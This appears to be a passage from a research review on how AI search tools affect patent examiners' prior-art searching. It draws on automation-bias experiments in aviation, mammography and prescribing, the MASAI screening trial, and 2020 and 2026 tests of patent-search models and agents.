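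The risk comes from documents that are useful but not decisive. Suppose the tool's first page of results includes one document on a bicycle helmet with a plain rear light and another on a motorcycle brake lamp that responds to deceleration. The examiner can combine them in an obviousness rejection, so the search feels finished. The applicant then argues that nobody would have combined the two, and wins. The headgear application would have settled the matter on its own, but the examiner never looked for it. An unaided examiner can make the same mistake, but the tool makes it more likely by providing satisfactory results before the examiner has tried other routes and noticed how the field is organised.

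Evidence that people stop sooner when AI gives them something satisfactory comes mainly from web search. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension and removed Google's AI summaries from the results pages of a randomly chosen group. On searches that would trigger a summary, people clicked 0.61 ordinary results per search without it and 0.38 with it, a fall of 38 percent. Searches that ended without any click were a third more common with the summary. People made as many searches either way and were equally satisfied, so those who looked at fewer sources did not feel they were missing anything.

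*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of a month of browsing by 900 American adults. People ended their session on 26 percent of results pages with an AI summary and 16 percent of pages without one. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for query wording and individual users' habits, though they do not claim that the summaries caused it.

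Many of these users wanted an answer and were right to stop once they had it. Neither study measured whether people missed a page they needed. The effect looks weaker in academic search, where users want the documents themselves. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 30 people searched a social science database with and without AI summaries of the top five results. When summaries were available, they clicked slightly fewer results and rewrote their queries slightly less often, but the differences and the sample were too small to support a conclusion. Participants also rarely expanded the summaries. Examiners have more in common with the people in this study than with someone checking a recipe, so the 38 percent figure is a poor guide to how much less they would search with AI summaries.

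### Borrowed vocabulary

An examiner who does keep searching may reuse terms from the tool's results. If the first twenty results use "helmets", "brake lights" and "accelerometers", the examiner is likely to put those terms in the next keyword query. That query returns more documents of the same kind and misses those that use "headgear", "lamp" and "inertia switch". A supervisor who checked the search log would see several queries and hours of diligent work, but *u* has fallen because the later queries look for the same kind of documents the tool had already found.

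In *The Power of Framing*, Poudel, Milkowski and Weninger (2025) tested whether search results shape the next query. They asked 600 people to search for news, choose one of three headlines and then write another query, for six rounds. Comparing the queries and headlines as vectors, they found that about 65 percent of the measured influence on the next query came from the person's previous query and 35 percent from the headline just chosen. The effect of any one headline faded in later rounds.

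The 35 percent is a share of the combined influence of only two factors, leaving out everything else that goes into a query, so the effect is smaller than it sounds. The real headlines were only 0.036 closer to the next query on the cosine scale than randomly shuffled ones. The participants also had no target to find, so they lost nothing by following an interesting headline. Examiners have a claim to return to, so the effect should be weaker for them.

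Borrowing words from the results can also help. If one of the tool's twenty results uses "headgear", the examiner learns a synonym they might never have thought of, and *u* can rise above its unaided level. The STAIRS lawyers badly needed such help. Whether a tool narrows or widens the later search depends on how varied its results are, and results sorted only by similarity to the query tend to be alike.

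Handing the later queries to software does not avoid the problem. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that AI agents, which run their own searches, drew more and more on earlier results for their later queries, which grew more specific with each round. The EPO's training text for examiners, *Final steps, Intermediate level* (2024), treats small result sets from over-specific queries as a sign that a search is incomplete.

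### Rank order

Ranking also leads examiners to look at the top results first, and people who are short of time rarely reach the end of the list. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, removing the AI summary raised clicks most for the first three ordinary results, and the summary reduced clicks mainly when it was at the top of the page. The top results are usually the best, so this pattern does not prove that people trust position over content. To separate the two, an experimenter has to show the same documents in different orders.

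*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a test on AI agents. The researchers swapped the positions of a document supporting a wrong answer and one supporting the right answer. The order affected which answer nine of the ten models adopted, with effects of 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the researchers detected an effect in only one. This suggests that order matters most when the searcher must decide what to open and when to stop. People may behave differently, but an examiner with a long list of results faces the same decisions.

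In the model, a relevant document left unread at rank 80 lowers *a* rather than *u*, because the tool did return it. When the tool finds most of the relevant documents, a low *a* can reduce the share the examiner finds more than a low *u* does. Suppose the tool finds 70 percent of the relevant documents and an unaided examiner finds 60 percent. If the examiner using the tool accepts only 80 percent of the relevant documents it returns (*a*) and finds 10 percent of those it misses (*u*), the total is 59 percent, slightly worse than the examiner alone. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) shows more generally that aided performance can fall below unaided performance even if the algorithm does significantly better than the person.

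Rank can also lower *u* by changing how examiners judge documents they find themselves. If a keyword search turns up a borderline document that the AI tool did not list, the examiner may treat its absence from the list as a reason to dismiss it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call this a raised diagnostic threshold, meaning that people demand stronger evidence before they act on something the software did not flag. More search time would not prevent this kind of miss, because the examiner has already seen the document.

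### Less time

Suppose an examiner has eight hours to search and spends two going through the tool's results, which leaves six for keyword and classification searches. If the office decides the tool has made searching faster and cuts the allowance to four hours, only two remain for those searches. The examiner may be as sceptical of the tool as before, but *u* falls because there is less time to act on that scepticism. An experiment that gives everyone the same generous time limit would not detect this loss.

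Using the tool also takes time, because someone has to open and reject its false leads. A tool set to miss as little as possible usually produces more of them. Alberdi and colleagues describe how false alarms can lead to an incomplete search through time pressure and mental overload, without trust in the software playing any part. Reviewing 100 documents at three minutes each takes five hours, more than half the time an American examiner typically has for the whole search.

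The EPO's training text also lists "Time has run out" among the situations in which an examiner may end a search without having found anything relevant. This is realistic, but it means that the hours an office allows help determine *u*. A manager who blames complacent examiners may be seeing the effect of a timetable the manager set.

### Reasonable reliance

Even a real fall in *u* can be sensible. If ten relevant documents exist for each application, a tool with 50 percent recall leaves five to find, while a tool with 98 percent recall leaves one for every five applications. An examiner who spent the same six hours looking in both cases would waste most of that time in the second. Alberdi and colleagues call this response "normative reliance". People correctly learn that an item the software has not flagged is probably not a target, so they look less. They then miss the target on the rare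 occasions when the software fails, even though their policy was sound.

By Kahn and colleagues' standard, the fall in *u* becomes bias when it is larger than the tool's record and the stakes justify. If the tool finds half of the same-field documents but only a sixth of the cross-field ones, an examiner who relies on it equally for both relies on it too heavily for the cross-field ones. Alberdi and colleagues point out that medical software can lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for a particular group. A patent tool could likewise reduce misses overall while letting through more inventions borrowed from another field.

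Examiners can hardly learn from experience how much to rely on the tool, because they see its precision every day but almost never see its recall. Strigini and colleagues note that cancers and software failures are both so rare in breast screening that readers may not notice when the failure rate changes. Examiners have even less evidence, because they seldom learn of a miss.

Asking examiners whether they trust the tool is not a reliable way to find out whether they rely on it too much. In breast screening, Alberdi and colleagues found that mammogram readers could over-rely on software even when they reported mistrusting it. They suggest that the software's mere presence may lead people to do less, as they sometimes do when they share a task with a colleague, and that people rely on it most when a case is uncertain and they have no better information. Measuring these effects requires experiments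 that compare people working with and without the tool on the same cases.

### When examiners share a tool

An office worried about misses might ask a second examiner to repeat the search. Repeating a task catches random slips, and a different person is likely to be good at different cases. Strigini and colleagues call these two benefits redundancy and diversity. A shared tool keeps most of the redundancy but removes much of the diversity, because it gives both examiners the same list with the same gaps.

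The columns below use the model to show how much this can matter. They assume that the tool has 70 percent recall, that *a* is 95 percent and *u* is 20 percent, and that the two examiners' errors are otherwise independent. They cover the two cases described earlier, in which unaided examiners find either 60 or 25 percent of the documents the tool misses.

| Who searches | Recall if tool-missed documents are no harder than others | Recall if tool-missed documents are harder |
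|---|---|---|
| One unaided examiner | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| One examiner with the tool | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Two unaided examiners | 84.0% | 78.8% |
| Two examiners with the same tool | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| One with the tool, one without | 89.0% | 81.1% |

Adding a second examiner to an unaided search gains 24 points in the first column and almost 19 in the second, but adding one to an aided search gains only 8 in either. In the first column, the tool therefore helps a single examiner but harms a pair. In the second, the aided pair stays slightly ahead because the unaided examiners were already missing the same hard documents. An office that tested the tool only on individuals would find the same 12.5-point gain in both cases, so it could not tell which case applied.

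When all the examiners in an office start from the same search tool, they are likely to miss a document that it ranks too low, year after year. Examiners who work unaided have different search habits, so when one overlooks a document, another may find it while handling a related application. Buying a second tool may not restore this variety, because different AI models often make similar errors.

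Shared tools also weaken one of the signs examiners use to decide that a search is complete. According to the EPO's training text, a search is probably complete when queries using different approaches lead to the same or similar documents. The text also advises examiners to use the results of other patent offices that have searched the same invention. Both are good advice when the searches are independent. If the same software produced the first list, suggested the words for the keyword query and supported the other office's search, the results will agree whether or not they include the decisive document.

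## Do people overlook what a computer aid fails to flag?

In all the experiments that tested this most directly, which used simulated flights, mammograms and drug prescriptions, people using an aid caught fewer of the items it failed to flag than people did without it. At least one of those aids still improved people's results overall, and a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women has since favoured AI support in breast screening.

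### Simulated flights

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and advised them, and some without. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Across the flights, 100 events required a response. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers told these students that the aid was fallible and that the map and gauges were always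 right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). Both groups faced the same events, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. These commission errors have no unaided comparison because students without the aid couldn't receive a wrong instruction.

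The students didn't trust the aid blindly; on average, they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Omission errors were more common among students who agreed that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. But these were undergraduates working for course credit, who had ten seconds to notice a gauge while also controlling a joystick, whereas examiners have hours and can go back over their work.

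### Cancers without a mark

In the early 2000s, British researchers studied software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software was far weaker than current AI, so the results are outdated as a guide to how much such tools find. They are more useful as evidence of how people respond when a tool fails.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. They deliberately included many cancers that the detection software had missed. The software had left nine of the mammograms with cancer unmarked and had marked only the wrong places on another 11. Twenty readers from British screening centres saw the mammograms with the software's output, and 19 other readers saw them without it.

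The unaided readers recalled 46 percent of the women with unmarked cancers for further tests, while the aided readers recalled 21 percent. Where the marks were in the wrong places, the unaided readers recalled 66 percent and the aided readers 53 percent.

The comparison was unplanned. The researchers recruited the unaided group only after the aided readers did surprisingly badly, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The aided readers also did worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly, recalling 81 percent of them, compared with 90 percent for the unaided readers. That difference was not statistically significant, but the software should have helped with those cancers, so the aided group may have been weaker. Subtracting nine points as a crude correction would still leave a gap of about 16 points on the unmarked cancers. However, the readers' qualifications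 suggest that the aided group was stronger, since 12 of its 20 readers were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 unaided readers.

Some of the cancers were probably impossible to see. When Alberdi and colleagues excluded six of these, the figures for unmarked cancers became 54 percent without the software and 33 percent with it.

The aided readers had all used the software in an earlier trial, where it missed about a third of cancers. In this experiment it missed two thirds, and nobody told them. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it was missing the same proportion as before. An examiner who has learned to trust a tool on bicycle helmets could likewise overlook a drop in its performance on a claim whose best prior art comes from another field.

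A second mammogram experiment, reported by the trade publication Patient Care, found a smaller effect. Doctors identified 37.4 percent of the cancers the software failed to mark when they worked without it, and 30.1 percent when they used it. The software made almost no difference for the cancers it marked.

A reader can miss an unmarked cancer by never looking at the right spot, or by seeing it and deciding it is harmless. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* offers evidence of both. The researchers think a mark draws attention to one area and away from others. In one experiment, people shown a misplaced mark were also more likely to find the cancer but call it benign. The same laboratory has seen this second effect in only some of its experiments.

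### Prescriptions without an alert

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-controlled of these experiments. The researchers asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe drugs for nine fictional patients. In each case, one of the requested drugs was clearly dangerous for that patient. Each student handled three cases without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect alerts, and the researchers randomly assigned cases to these conditions.

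Without alerts, the students prescribed the dangerous drug in 49.1 percent of cases. Correct alerts cut this rate to 8.3 percent. When the system failed to flag the dangerous drug, the rate rose to 77.8 percent. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time, and the researchers had told them to always check it because the alerts were occasionally wrong.

The incorrect system also raised a false alarm about a safe drug in every case. Students then left out that drug (a commission error) 64.3 percent of the time, compared with 7.4 percent without alerts. Students who had dealt with the false alarm may have felt they had found the problem and stopped looking, so the 29-point rise in omissions could come from the false alarm as well as from the missing alert. AI search tools usually produce the same combination, because a list that leaves out the decisive document still contains other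 documents.

The students were also inexperienced, and nobody could come to harm. Lyell and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates for working hospitals.

| Items people caught | Flagged, without aid | Flagged, with aid | Unflagged, without aid | Unflagged, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flights | 82% | 94% | 97% | 59% |
| Mammograms, British readers | 90% | 81% | 46% | 21% |
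| Mammograms, second experiment | 83% | 83% | 37% | 30% |
| Prescriptions | 51% | 92% | 51% | 22% |

The flight researchers counted any response to an unflagged event as noticing it, but required a correct response to a flagged one. Readers can therefore compare the aided and unaided figures in that row, but not the flagged and unflagged ones.

### How the average can rise while unflagged items suffer

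In the flight experiment, students responded correctly to about 83 of the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, compared with 72 without the aid. With the aid, they responded correctly to about two fewer of the six events it failed to announce and about four fewer of the six for which it gave wrong instructions. Their total score still rose from 83.7 to 88.7 out of 100. The average loss per unannounced event was about three times the average gain per correctly announced event, but there were almost 15 times as many correctly announced events.

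According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid outperformed those with it. In the NASA report's figures, they did so on the 12 events where the aid failed, but not across all 100 events.

If alerts caught 90 percent of dangerous prescriptions and students behaved as they did in the prescribing experiment, they would miss 8.3 percent of the flagged errors and 77.8 percent of the unflagged ones, or about 15 percent altogether, compared with 49 percent unaided. By the joint-recall formula, alerts would reduce total misses as long as they caught more than about 41 percent of errors. This assumes that people rely equally on good and bad alert systems, but they may well rely more on the good ones.

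An average can also combine people an aid helps with people it hinders. In the earlier British trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without the software, which had no significant effect on average. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the data by how skilled the reader was and how difficult the cancer was to detect. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six most skilled readers detected 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult ones.

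That second result comes from only 90 pairs of readings and amounts to about 13 extra misses. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 26 points. The researchers also set the group boundaries after fitting their model to the data, and they call the analysis exploratory. The finding is a good reason to check results separately for the best examiners and the hardest applications, but it is not enough to conclude that software harms experts.

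### Wrong advice from newer systems

Much of the later work on AI and doctors has measured commission errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

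Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. Nobody rated the images without a suggestion, so these gaps combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. The AI also gave an answer every time, so the radiologists never had to notice an omission. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI product was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to practice.

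In a 2025 experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors read 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers chose the rating "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without AI and 7 times with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times either way. Experience clearly helped in both experiments, but it fully protected readers only in this one, which was very small.

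Language models have made the advice longer and more persuasive. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed cases, saw a model's output and answered again. When the model's response was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The odds ratio for this effect was 46, but its confidence interval ran from 6 to almost 5,900, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Unchanged answers are also ambiguous, because a physician who sensibly ignored bad advice would give the same answer again.

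*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline, which makes such results easier to interpret. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, and incorrect advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

These experiments reveal little about omissions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, recorded automation bias only when a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, so overlooking something the AI never mentioned would not have counted. Yet a fluent answer that leaves out the right diagnosis can look complete. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident prose makes over-reliance more likely, but found no study that tested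 this directly.

Doctors also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those without one scored 74, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Current models are much stronger than that one, so people lose more by ignoring them. People also see fewer failures, so they get less practice at spotting them.

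### A large trial of AI-supported screening

The best evidence for AI support comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them read it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening detected 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading work.

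The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, because detecting more cancers does not prove that fewer were missed. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cancers) and 1.76 in the standard group (93 cancers).

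Lund University describes this as 12 percent fewer interval cancers. That count is correct, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial did not establish a reduction. It was designed to show that AI support was at most 20 percent worse, and it did. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5 percent against 73.8 percent. In both groups, 98.5 percent of healthy women were correctly cleared.

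Together with the interval cancers, the sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. That is 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared there afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have gone unnoticed until the next screening, or never caused symptoms. Sensitivity also counts only cancers that were eventually found, so it leaves out any that screening missed in either group and that caused no symptoms for two years. Recall calculated from patent citations has the same weakness.

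MASAI measured how much the radiologists and the AI found together, and AI support did well by that measure. It did not separately measure how carefully the radiologists looked where the AI flagged nothing. They could have missed more of the cancers with low risk scores while the AI helped them catch enough others to compensate. Researchers could investigate this by running the same software on the standard group's mammograms afterwards and comparing how many low-score cancers each group's radiologists caught. That comparison would be imperfect, because the AI group's low-risk mammograms generally had one reader instead of two.

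A larger trial may narrow the uncertainty about interval cancers. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that Britain has begun recruiting for EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women.

### Where combining people and AI helped and hurt

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to do better than the stronger of the two when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI.

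Human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone on decisions, such as classifying images or making diagnoses. They did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, than on decisions. But only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and the gain over the better partner was not clearly different from zero. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's models.

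Judging whether a document defeats a claim is a decision, so this is a warning for examiners. Finding the document fits neither category well. An examiner has to invent queries, which is partly creative, and the collection may contain relevant documents that neither the examiner nor the AI finds. The analysis also compared overall performance, so a human-AI combination could count as a success even if people overlooked more of what the AI missed.

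### Loss of skill

People can also become worse at working without the tool. The tumour-detection study that the International AI Safety Report cites is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). At four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel, they examined only the colonoscopies that doctors performed without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

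Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 percent of 648, a fall of about a fifth.

The researchers did not randomly assign patients or doctors, and they had no comparison centres that went without AI. Patients who had colonoscopies without AI in the later period may have been less likely to have adenomas. The centres were also busier in that period, with almost 1,400 colonoscopies including those with AI, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. Three months is a short time for experienced specialists to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse.

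If relying on a tool does weaken examiners' unaided searching, it would also distort later tests of the tools. Suppose an examiner could find 60 percent of relevant documents unaided, but only 50 percent after three years of using an AI search tool. An office that first measured unaided search at that point would use 50 percent as its baseline and overstate the tool's benefit by ten percentage points. To avoid this error, offices need to measure unaided search before they introduce a tool.

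### From images to documents

Lyell and colleagues' prescribing task is the closest match to document search, because the students had to open a reference to discover what the alerts had missed, whereas in the other experiments the evidence was already on the screen or the film. But the students had a single authoritative reference and a short list of drugs to look up, so they knew where the answer would be.

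The British readers had four mammogram images for each woman, and any visible cancer that the aid left unmarked was somewhere on them. The helmet examiner, by contrast, will see the headgear application only after thinking of another word or category to search. The examiner also has to decide when to stop searching, which the reader of an image hardly does. A tool can therefore reduce an examiner's effort in more ways than a radiologist's, and its effect on unflagged items could be larger.

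The effect could also be smaller in patent search, because searchers find less to begin with. Unaided students noticed 97 percent of the flight events, so their rate could drop a long way. The STAIRS lawyers found about 20 percent of the relevant documents, so complacency could have lowered their rate by at most 20 points. An examiner may also learn a new term from a search result and use it to find a document the tool missed, whereas a mark on one part of a mammogram does little to help a reader find a cancer elsewhere. And an examiner who misses one document can sometimes reject the claim with another. The percentages from these experiments therefore can't serve as estimates for patent search.

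A computer aid can leave a mammogram unmarked, and Alberdi and colleagues suspect that readers took the absence of marks as reassurance. Similarity search differs because it always returns a list, so the examiner never has an empty result to interpret.

Missed cancers are often diagnosed later, so MASAI could count them after two years. A relevant document missed in a patent search usually stays undiscovered because patents are rarely challenged. A patent office that copied MASAI's design would therefore have no comparable outcome to count, and would have to plant known documents instead.

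## Does AI help people find prior art in controlled tests?

Most controlled tests of AI patent search don't involve people. Researchers give the software a patent application and count how many known documents it returns. Two studies from 2020 did involve people, but search software has changed so much since then that their results are mainly of historical interest. One of them, however, examined a problem that better software may only partly solve.

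### When the applicant chooses the words

An AI search tool works from the applicant's text. In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) describe a bias that comes from gaps in this text rather than from the tool's training. They call the problem "input incompleteness" and note that it may result from strategic behaviour. Applicants have little reason to use words that would lead a search straight to the closest prior art.

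Suppose the helmet inventor's attorney rewrites claim 1 as "a cranial enclosure bearing a luminous element whose output varies with negative acceleration". This covers much the same product, but a tool that matches text will now look for documents that resemble the new wording, and may return patents on accelerometers and dimmable lamps. An examiner who knows about cycling will recognize a brake light on a helmet and search for that. In the joint-recall formula, this knowledge raises *t* if the examiner uses it to give the tool a better query, and *u* if the examiner uses it to find the document by another route.

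Text matching can also fail on patents whose wording nobody meant to obscure. *Evaluating Prior Art Search with Large Language Models* (Chikkamath, Andersson and Endres, 2026) gives the example of a "wireless power transfer system", which other patents call "inductive charging" or "resonant coupling". The word "crown" can mean a dental prosthesis, a gear component or a bottle cap. A description may also introduce "a heat-resistant composite material" once and then call it "the material", so software that reads one passage at a time misses that it is heat-resistant.

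Applicants may also have a legitimate reason for vague wording. Setchi and Spasić (2020), in *AI-assisted patent prior art searching*, note that applicants use abstract or generic terms to get the widest protection. For example, a claim to "fastening means" covers both screws and glue. An examiner usually can't tell whether the drafter was trying to broaden the claim or hide it, and the vague wording makes the search harder in either case.

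In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, people who were not patent examiners searched for prior art against a single application. Some used a machine-learning tool and others a conventional keyword search, and some received expert advice. The machine-learning tool was biased towards documents whose text resembled the claims, and people needed domain expertise to find the most relevant prior art. Observational data from patent examination supported the same conclusion. Choudhury and colleagues also found that skills specific to one generation of search technology mattered, so someone who is good at keyword queries won't necessarily use a newer tool well.

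The experiment shows that a tool can steer people away from the closest document, but it tested only one application, so it can't show how often this happens. More participants would not help, because they would all face the same claims and prior art. If the closest document had shared the application's vocabulary, the machine-learning tool might have found it without expert advice.

It is also unclear how the result applies to examiners. They already have some of the knowledge that the advice supplied, so the tool might mislead them less. But advice is easier to use, because someone who receives a hint knows there is something to look for. An examiner has to think of the right fact unprompted, while already looking at a list of plausible documents.

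Newer language models can probably recognise a brake light from a clumsy description, so disguising an invention with synonyms should work less well than it did in 2020. But applicants can use the same models. An attorney could try several wordings in a commercial search tool before filing and keep the one that ranks the closest document lowest.

### The British feasibility study

The UK Intellectual Property Office commissioned the other 2020 study, in which Setchi and Spasić of Cardiff University built a prototype search tool with examiners' help. The prototype first sorted an application into civil engineering, computer technology or transport. It then matched the application to topics within that field, extracted keywords, and suggested related words from a thesaurus and word vectors. The examiner edited the resulting query, and a search engine returned up to 30 patents.

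Six examiners, two from each field, tested it, and each pair reviewed about ten applications. To reduce bias, the researchers shuffled the results for each application together with 30 randomly chosen patents from the same field. The examiners marked each patent as relevant, possibly relevant or irrelevant.

When "possibly relevant" patents are counted as relevant, precision averaged 38 percent, and the first ten results contained three to five relevant patents. The examiners agreed that this hit rate was higher than their usual tools gave them, but nobody searched the same applications with those tools to compare. In a focus group, the examiners were disappointed by how many irrelevant patents they had seen. They did not know that the researchers had added random patents.

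Setchi and Spasić found that the prototype returned some useful patents, but they did not measure recall, so the study does not show what the prototype missed. It also does not show whether the examiners would have found the useful patents themselves.

The two examiners in each pair used the same tool but wrote their own queries for the same applications, and only 14 to 23 percent of all the patents they retrieved between them appeared in both sets of results. For one transport application, one examiner searched for "vehicle car load floor spare wheel", while the other combined "floor" with alternatives such as "raise" or "lift" and "clip" or "hold". The earlier calculation assumed that two examiners with the same tool would see the same list, which fits a tool that uses the whole application as its query much better than one that has examiners write their own.

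Some of the variety came from mistakes. One civil engineering examiner joined "water", "fluid" and "liquid" with AND, which retrieves only documents containing all three synonyms. The examiners also disagreed about relevance. In transport, they agreed so little on the patents both had retrieved (a kappa of about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) that Setchi and Spasić considered the results for that field invalid.

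They recommended that AI retrieve and rank documents while an examiner continued to write the search statement, a summary of what might be new about the invention. Their reason was that no effective algorithm could turn an application into a search statement. They also called for a more rigorous test with more patents and examiners. AI agents now write their own patent queries, so the technical reason no longer holds, but the tests of these agents have not involved examiners.

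### Recall without a person

Three studies from 2026 report how much current tools find. All of them tested software alone.

Questel, which sells patent-search software, tested its own similarity-search model in *Citation-Driven Multi-View Training for Patent Embeddings* (Djemmal, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). The test used 10,000 patents as queries. Its main reference set for novelty and obviousness consisted of X citations, which are documents that count against a claim on their own, and Y citations, which do so in combination with another document. The model placed 58 percent of these documents in its first ten results and 87 percent in its first 100.

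These figures are high partly because the collection held only 75,050 patents. The reference set also included later patents that cited the query patent, and a later patent can't be prior art against an earlier one. Every model in the test read only the first 512 tokens of each text, which is a few hundred words, so nothing after that point affected the patent's vector.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Novel or Not?*, built a harder test from 1,000 American applications. The task was to find the prior art that the examiner cited in the first office action, within a collection of just over a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers. The best similarity model, PatEmbed-Large, placed 46 percent of the cited patents in its first 100 results, compared with 24 percent for BM25, a standard word-matching method. Matching by meaning clearly helps, but the list still left out more than half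 of the cited patents.

Djemmal and colleagues also tested PatEmbed-Large and found that its recall at 100 was 82 percent. Wang and colleagues used a patent collection about 13 times larger and a different reference set, so it's unclear how much each difference contributed to the gap. A buyer would judge the same product very differently depending on which of the two figures they saw.

Wang and colleagues also tested AI agents. The strongest, Claude Opus 5, found 46 percent of the cited patents within the first hundred patents in its search. This matched a single PatEmbed-Large search, although the agent used a weaker similarity model that found 32 percent on its own. The agent made up the difference by searching repeatedly and also using keyword tools.

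Over its whole search of up to 50 steps, Claude Opus 5 found 48.7 percent of the cited documents, opened 35.6 percent and relied on 32.4 percent in its draft office action. It therefore left out about a third of the cited documents it had found, and an examiner who reads only the draft might never learn that the agent had found them. The agent's final decision still agreed with the real office action in 87 percent of cases. But an agent can reach the right decision with weaker documents than the examiner had, and a rejection based on weak documents may not survive the applicant's reply.

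PatSnap, another patent-data company, ran a broader test. *PatentAgentBench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 80 novelty searches through a commercial patent-search service. The reference set combined the X citations from several patent offices that had examined the same invention, so it depended less on what one examiner found. The best recall was 34 percent in the first ten results and 42 percent in the first 100.

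| Software tested | Reference set | Collection | Recall in first 10 | Recall in first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questel's similarity model (Djemmal and colleagues) | X and Y citations, including those by later patents | 75,050 patents | 58% | 87% |
| PatEmbed-Large (Wang and colleagues) | Patents cited in the first US office action | 1.01 million patents | 23% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 agent (Wang and colleagues) | Patents cited in the first US office action | 1.01 million patents | 19% | 46% |
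| Best agent (Hu and colleagues) | X citations from several offices | Commercial patent database | 34% | 42% |

PatSnap's novelty test used four harnesses, the programs that pass an agent's instructions to its tools. The model GLM-5.3 got the test's best score when running in Codex, but scored between 12 and 22 percent in the other three harnesses. Runs that still failed after several attempts counted toward the average, so some low scores may reflect crashes rather than poor searching. An office therefore can't judge a complete product by testing only the underlying model.

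Hu and colleagues also ran 80 invalidity searches, in which the agent looks for prior art against a granted patent. The reference documents for these searches came from official decisions on patent challenges, so they probably included some that the original examiners had missed. The best combination of model and harness found 55 percent of the reference documents. GPT-5.6-Sol in the Claude Code harness placed 21 percent in its first five results and 32 percent in its whole list. The agents had each patent's number and the decisions are public, so some of the answers could have been in a model's training data.

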